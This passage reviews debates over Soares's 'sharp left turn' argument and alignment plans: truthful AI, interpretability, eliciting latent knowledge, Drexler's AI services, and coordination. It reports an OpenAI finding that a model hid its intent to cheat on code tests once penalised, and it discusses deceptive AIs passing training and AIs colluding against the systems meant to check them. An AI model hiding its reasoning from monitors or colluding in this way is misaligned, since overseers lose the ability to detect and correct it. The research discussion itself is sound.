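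A one-line comment, apparently by Hubinger, quotes that concession and offers two web links. Another commenter defended him more fully, saying that his remarks seemed to be about how to get a solution adopted once someone has one, and perhaps about what a solution should look like. The commenter added that anyone who wanted to criticise Hubinger's ideas for building an aligned AGI should read his published proposals. This complaint is fair, and it shows a drawback of the imagined dialogues, which is that readers can't check a private conversation. It doesn't answer Soares's doubt about whether the link would last.

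### Truthful AI, and the problem of making diamonds

Soares stated his two questions most directly in a dialogue with an imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt about the paper *Truthful AI*. The imaginary Cotton-Barratt suggests training AI to be truthful, so that people can ask it whether it is plotting to deceive them and how to fix the problem. Soares asks why truthfulness would be more likely than any other trained habit to survive the sharp left turn.

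Soares compares training an AI to tell its operators the truth with an easier task, building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, and this AI wouldn't need to be corrigible. Soares still thinks nobody knows how to build it. Training could produce an AI that makes diamond-like things in many environments but would do something else after the sharp left turn. Truth is harder to define than diamond because it depends on what the operators believe, how the AI translates its concepts into theirs, and what it can honestly leave out.

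One commenter tried to design the training for a diamond-making AI. It would practise in simulated worlds with different subatomic physics, so that it would still recognise diamond when its theory of matter changed. In other worlds it could tamper with its sensors, and the developers would train it not to. A second commenter replied that a deceptive AI could behave well until training was over, and that any step of the form "train it on X so that it learns Y" takes alignment for granted. A third expected ordinary gradient descent to succeed because diamond is a natural concept, but thought human values and corrigibility were much more fragile.

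The *Truthful AI* team said that Soares had mistaken the paper's purpose. *Truthful AI* was partly about truthfulness as an aim for governance, and partly meant to encourage research that would help with both truthfulness and alignment. The main writer of its alignment appendix wrote that training an AI to be truthful was not in itself a plan for any of the central problems. But Soares had some reason to read the paper as he did. The appendix said that work on truthfulness would meet many of the same difficulties as work on alignment, and that truthfulness which held up in more powerful systems might solve alignment outright.

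On the EA Forum copy of Soares's post, another of the paper's authors said much the same and called the idea of using a fully truthful AI for alignment "a hypothetical sideshow". The author hoped that standards of truthfulness would leave society better prepared, and that the subject would attract talented people who weren't working on alignment. The author accepted that Soares could fairly criticise the choice not to work on the hard part, but denied having missed the point. The hard part still seemed to the author too unclear to attack directly, and premature attempts might produce work that later proved irrelevant. The author preferred to build up knowledge around the problem and return to it from time to time.

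Soares's questions are useful for finding out whether a plan addresses the sharp left turn, but not whether a project with another aim is worthwhile.

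## The case against interpretability and plans that avoid the problem

Ratings measure how an AI behaves, but a deceptive AI can behave well. Interpretability researchers look inside the network instead and try to work out what its internal numbers represent and how they produce its answers. With good enough tools, developers could catch an AI planning to deceive them even while its behaviour looked perfect.

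### Reading an AI's thoughts

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for pessimism about interpretability in the list on MIRI's website. In item 25 he complains that researchers can graph where a network directs its attention but can't tell whether the network is planning to kill them. In item 33 he suspects better tools would not be enough, because an AI's concepts are probably so alien that its thoughts wouldn't translate into human ones.

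Two of his points would apply even if interpretability tools worked. Knowing that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger system that isn't (item 26). And when developers train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts, the training rewards both removing those thoughts and making them harder to detect (item 27).

OpenAI researchers reported a similar effect in March 2025. A model they were training, which writes out its reasoning before answering, had learned to cheat on the tests that graded its code, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. When the researchers penalised it heavily for such statements, it largely stopped making them but went on cheating. Their detector monitored the model's written reasoning rather than its internal numbers, so the result supports item 27 only by analogy.

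Soares is warmer towards the field and wants humanity to put more effort into it. He doubts only that it is enough. In an imaginary dialogue with Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, he says interpretability would solve the central problem only if three things were true:

- The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts in an AGI that has taken the sharp left turn.
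- The AGI happens to have a design that lets people aim it at a concept of their choosing.
- The tools give people such a deep understanding of the AGI that they can use it to do the aiming.

Soares is sceptical of all three. He expects interpretability to make some other plan more effective, but in 2022 he didn't see such a plan. He also thought researchers' goals were too modest. They were making progress on easier targets, but they could keep doing so without ever becoming able to understand and rebuild an AGI in the short time available after someone first made one.

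On the EA Forum copy of Soares's post, a commenter pointed out that neuroscientists learn about human brains largely by studying the brains of other animals. Another commenter, guessing at Soares's view, replied that a complete understanding of a chimpanzee's mind would be quite useful, but that humans would still pose a new problem and researchers would have much less time to solve it.

According to an Alignment Forum comment, apparently by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, more ambitious interpretability work would need tools that keep working when developers change the AI's design or when its concepts shift while it runs. The tools would also need to tie structures inside the AI firmly to things people understand, and guarantee that no dangerous thinking bypasses those structures. The comment adds that understanding a hundred parts separately is not the same as understanding the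 system they form. Single artificial neurons, for example, are very simple, but networks of them are still mysterious.

Interpretability made progress after 2022. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps a Claude model took to reach its answers, and found that the model chose possible rhymes before writing a line of verse. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

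Nanda himself became more cautious. In a May 2025 post, "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI", he argued that researchers were not on course to detect deception with high confidence in very capable systems, partly because it is hard to show that nothing has been missed. He still considered interpretability a valuable layer of defence alongside others. In December 2025 his team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would judge its methods by how much they helped with specific safety problems.

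Nanda's later view of what interpretability can achieve is close to Soares's, though Nanda reached it without relying on a sharp left turn. They differ on how useful a partial tool is. If problems appear gradually, a detector that catches many of them gives developers a chance to learn from them and fix them, but its earlier successes matter much less if most problems appear after a sudden change that also makes the detector fail.

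### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a more specific way to find out what an AI knows. Its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows it. The AI may know the diamond is gone, but a person who sees only the picture would say it is still there.

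ARC wants to train a reporter, an extra part of the system that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that translates what the AI knows would do well on those cases, but so would one that predicts what a person would say. The two would give different answers when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, and ELK is the problem of training the first kind.

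Soares discusses a plan that adds an adversary to bring out bad behaviour, so that the reporter can detect it and gradient descent can remove it. His first objection is that gradient descent probably can't easily correct an AI whose new abilities came from elsewhere.

His second objection is that the AI's concepts may suddenly become unreadable to the reporter. He imagines an observer scanning our ancestors' brains throughout evolution. The observer decodes the visual system and keeps up well through the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics. Tools that could show what an animal was seeing are little help in reading thoughts about topology.

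A reporter might keep up with the AI by becoming much more capable itself, but Soares then asks what would keep the reporter honest through its own sharp left turn. He asks the same question about truthful AI.

A researcher working on ELK replied that the plan did not depend on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, since the AI might not know. ARC hoped truthful answers to a narrow set of questions would be enough to judge an action's consequences, even if much of the AI's thinking remained hard to understand. The researcher also said ELK was not meant to solve the sharp left turn. Another commenter thought the turn was still relevant to ELK, because it might stop the reporter from generalizing from questions people can answer to questions they can't.

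### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied to Soares's post in a long comment. He agreed that an AI could gain abilities from sources other than gradient descent, and discussed four of them.

An AI might search internally for hypotheses that fit the data or for plans that work. Christiano thought aligning this search would be much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers can't reach it directly. They would have to get gradient descent to produce a network that aligns its own search, and he saw no reason in principle why they couldn't.

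A kind of natural selection might also take place inside the network, where patterns of thought that gain influence could come to dominate its behaviour even if nothing predicted that they would be useful. Christiano found this trickier because the AI has less control over the process. One possible remedy was to give the AI a deliberate search more powerful than the accidental one, which seemed tough to him but not obviously impossible.

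The third source is reasoning about how to think better. Christiano hoped that an AI that had been aligned so far would choose ways of thinking that kept it aligned. He wrote that if humans had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to build a culture that increased it, at least where they were deliberately shaping their culture.

Finally, an AI might adopt a new algorithm with alignment problems of its own, even while trying to stay aligned, just as people who want humanity to flourish might build an AI that destroys it. Christiano considered this a real danger. But an aligned AI would also be working on the problem, so he thought people should prepare it for that as they would prepare future humans.

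His answers on the third and fourth sources assume that the AI is aligned when the new gains begin. They are good answers to the worry that these gains will spoil an AI's goals, but they don't help if its goals were already wrong in ways that hadn't yet affected its behaviour. Soares expects many such faults to begin to matter only at the turn.

Christiano found the second objection less useful. ARC usually asked how to find a good reporter at the end of a single step of gradient descent, given a good one at the beginning. A reporter updated this way wouldn't have to decode a fully trained model's alien thinking from scratch. Christiano said the objection therefore either meant "you might not be able to solve ELK" or repeated the first objection. He asked for an example of the thinking an AI might do that a reporter couldn't follow.

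### Whether the turn is too vague to guide research

Christiano's larger complaint was that Soares had described the turn too vaguely for anyone to work on it. ARC would write down a particular way an AI's abilities might generalize, such as through longer chains of logical deduction, then check whether a proposed alignment method would generalize with them. It added any gap to a list of problems. ARC couldn't add a "capabilities well" to the list until someone explained what it looked like and why it would defeat a given method.

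Wentworth objected that this approach assumes that finding a faithful, concrete statement of the problem is not the hard part. Researchers often notice the same kind of obstacle repeatedly before they can define it. He thought they should concentrate on such obstacles and mostly dismiss plans that don't address them. He compared ignoring evidence because nobody has formalized it to refusing to have any opinion about an updated covid vaccine until a large clinical trial is finished.

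Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant that researchers should be able to give examples of a difficulty and show how it makes particular plans fail, not that they had to describe it formally. He would have accepted Wentworth's point if people had examined many plausible plans, found that they all failed in a similar way, and named that pattern the sharp left turn. But he said that existing plans failed for more basic reasons, and that he knew of none that overcame those and then failed because of a sharp left turn.

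Christiano compared the dispute to one in cryptography, where an engineer wants to stop attackers from secretly placing themselves between two people who are communicating, and a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. He thought people who are good at security spend most of their time on particular attacks. Wentworth answered, "This was a good reply, I basically buy it."

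Christiano's argument is stronger as advice about research than as evidence against the turn. If a plan fails for a basic reason, nobody can tell whether it would have survived a sharp left turn, so the lack of examples is to be expected whether or not the turn is a real risk. But if Soares wants other researchers to change what they work on, it is reasonable to ask him for an example they can use.

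### Separate AI services

Some plans try to make the world safe without aligning an AI that has gone through the sharp left turn. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested building many AI services that each do a limited kind of task, instead of one general agent. Soares expects this to fail because either the services will lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful and won't matter much, or one of them will have it and its developers will face the whole alignment problem. He also expects someone else's single general AI to end the world before people using separate services can prevent it.

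One commenter said that MIRI's misrepresentation of Drexler's ideas might be among the most harmful things it had done to the field. The commenter argued that intelligent systems are very often modular and that modules are easier to oversee because people can watch what passes between them, just as three plotters would be much easier to catch if they had to do all their talking on a Slack channel that you could read. Modules would also let researchers work on some of the hard problems separately. Another commenter thought that narrow AI could solve the strawberry puzzle, and that combining narrow systems would be the only workable approach if alignment proved unsolvable.

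In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler says the objection confuses his services model with a separate argument about preventing collusion among AI systems, which does not depend on limiting their intelligence. He thinks developers could use systems that perform at a superintelligent level by making the systems diverse and giving them competing roles, so that they check one another. He adds that even systems Yudkowsky would call weak could be excellent at engineering design, strategic planning and testing other systems for faults.

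Yudkowsky rejects plans that rely on AIs to keep each other in check in items 34 and 35 of the list on MIRI's website. He expects superintelligences to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because they can reason about each other's code and people can't. Suppose an AI whose secret goal is to make staples designs nanotechnology, and an AI whose secret goal is to make paperclips checks the designs. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approved its work.

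Drexler answers that defectors make large human conspiracies harder to sustain, and that deliberate diversity could make collusion among AI systems harder still. He thinks only something like a theorem would justify dismissing such a promising approach. The staples example shows only that two AIs could collude. Drexler's argument establishes only that some arrangements might prevent this, so developers would still need to know whether they had built one of them.

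The services plan also depends on what companies choose to build. One forum commenter thought GPT-4 was already more unified in 2023 than people would have expected from Drexler's earlier writing.

### Political coordination

Soares's imaginary Andrew Critch, named after an AI safety researcher, proposes that the leading AI teams agree not to race or cut corners. Soares answers that this stopped being possible around late 2015. He still endorses attempts to form such an alliance because it would relieve some of the time pressure. But he says its members would also need leaders who can tell good plans from bad ones, and a way to end the danger before outsiders build their own AGI.

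The imaginary Critch then suggests global regulation. Soares accepts that good enough global coordination would be a way to win, but thinks the world is nowhere near it. He expects that officials won't be able to recognise a real solution and that the cost of building a dangerous AI will fall every year. He recommends that people who disagree with him practise on something easier, such as preparing the world for the next pandemic. A later commenter thought that events since the post had made Critch's strategy look considerably better, though still more likely to fail than succeed.

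### Natural abstractions

Soares gives much more credit to Wentworth's research on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds will form many of the same ones. If researchers understood the mathematics behind this, they might be able to find a concept such as "diamond" inside an AGI and aim the AGI at it, even after the AGI's way of thinking had changed.

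Rob Bensinger of MIRI read a draft and asked why Wentworth's work counted as attacking the problem when Drexler's proposed language for AI components did not. Soares replied that Drexler hoped to avoid ever using an AI that had taken the sharp left turn, while Wentworth was trying to understand the concepts of one that had. Soares still thought Wentworth was probably wrong. He thought it slightly more likely that interpretability would succeed wildly enough to let people aim one of the first AGIs, but he rated both as very unlikely.

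In a comment, Wentworth corrected the dialogue's claim that he now worked mostly on describing human values. He was studying how abstractions come to be represented inside thinking systems, which he called "a much more ambitious version of interpretability". A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Soares's post was more pessimistic than Soares. The commenter argued that two minds that share a concept may still represent it in different formats, and expected a great many formats to be equally natural.

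### Soares's tally and the 2025 book

A footnote in Soares's post sorts the approaches by whether they address the central problem:

- About three approaches supported by MIRI, including work by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, attack part of it. At the pace of the previous decade, he expected such work to need a century.
- Natural abstractions might help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations. Sufficiently ambitious interpretability might count as a second approach of this kind.
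- Current interpretability and a programme called concept extrapolation mostly don't address it, but might make AI slightly safer if other research did.
- At least nine approaches assume the problem away or hope to avoid it. They include ELK, truthful AI, AI services, political coordination, the training plans of Hebbar, Hubinger, Shah and Ngo, and "superbabies", children born with greater intelligence who might grow up to solve the problem.

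Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman developed concept extrapolation to update an AI's goals correctly whenever its picture of the world changed. Their first test used photographs of faces with words written on them. In the labelled photographs the word always matched the expression, so an AI couldn't tell which one the label referred to. It then saw smiling faces with "SAD" written on them, and had to recognise that the labels had two possible meanings. Soares thought it worthwhile to have an AI ask people about such cases, but he didn't see how it would help anyone aim an AGI. Someone, apparently Armstrong, replied in a comment that asking was a minor part of the method, and that the main task was to generate a set of possible goals, at least one of which humanity could survive.

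Soares was slightly surprised by how many of the approaches had some bearing on the problem, although he thought most researchers' time went into the others. His count depends heavily on his own reading of each plan. For example, he put ELK among the plans that assume the problem won't arise, but Christiano's reply shows that ARC had considered several ways an AI might gain abilities outside gradient descent, even if Christiano was too optimistic about them.

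Yudkowsky and Soares returned to some of these plans in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still considered interpretability worthwhile, and still argued that seeing a dangerous thought in an AI does not tell its makers how to build one without such thoughts. They were more critical of having AI systems do the alignment research, a plan OpenAI had made prominent in 2023. They accepted that fairly weak AI might help with interpretability. But they argued that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than the best human researchers, and that nobody could safely trust such an AI until someone had solved alignment.

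This objection is strongest if people have to take the AI's answer on trust. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Computers can already check a mathematical proof from an untrusted AI, but no comparable test exists for a claim that a new AI is aligned. Yudkowsky had argued in items 29 and 30 of the list on MIRI's website that people can't work out all the consequences of a plan that relies on knowledge they lack.

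One forum critic of the book suggested using a large group of roughly human-level AIs without building anything smarter. The critic claimed only that nobody should be more than 90% sure this would fail. Another commenter replied that a whole civilization of such AIs could go wrong in ways a single one would not, and might itself build a more powerful, misaligned AI, as humans seem likely to do.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, although Soares had written in 2022 that global coordination could not be achieved and that the world would still need technical solutions.
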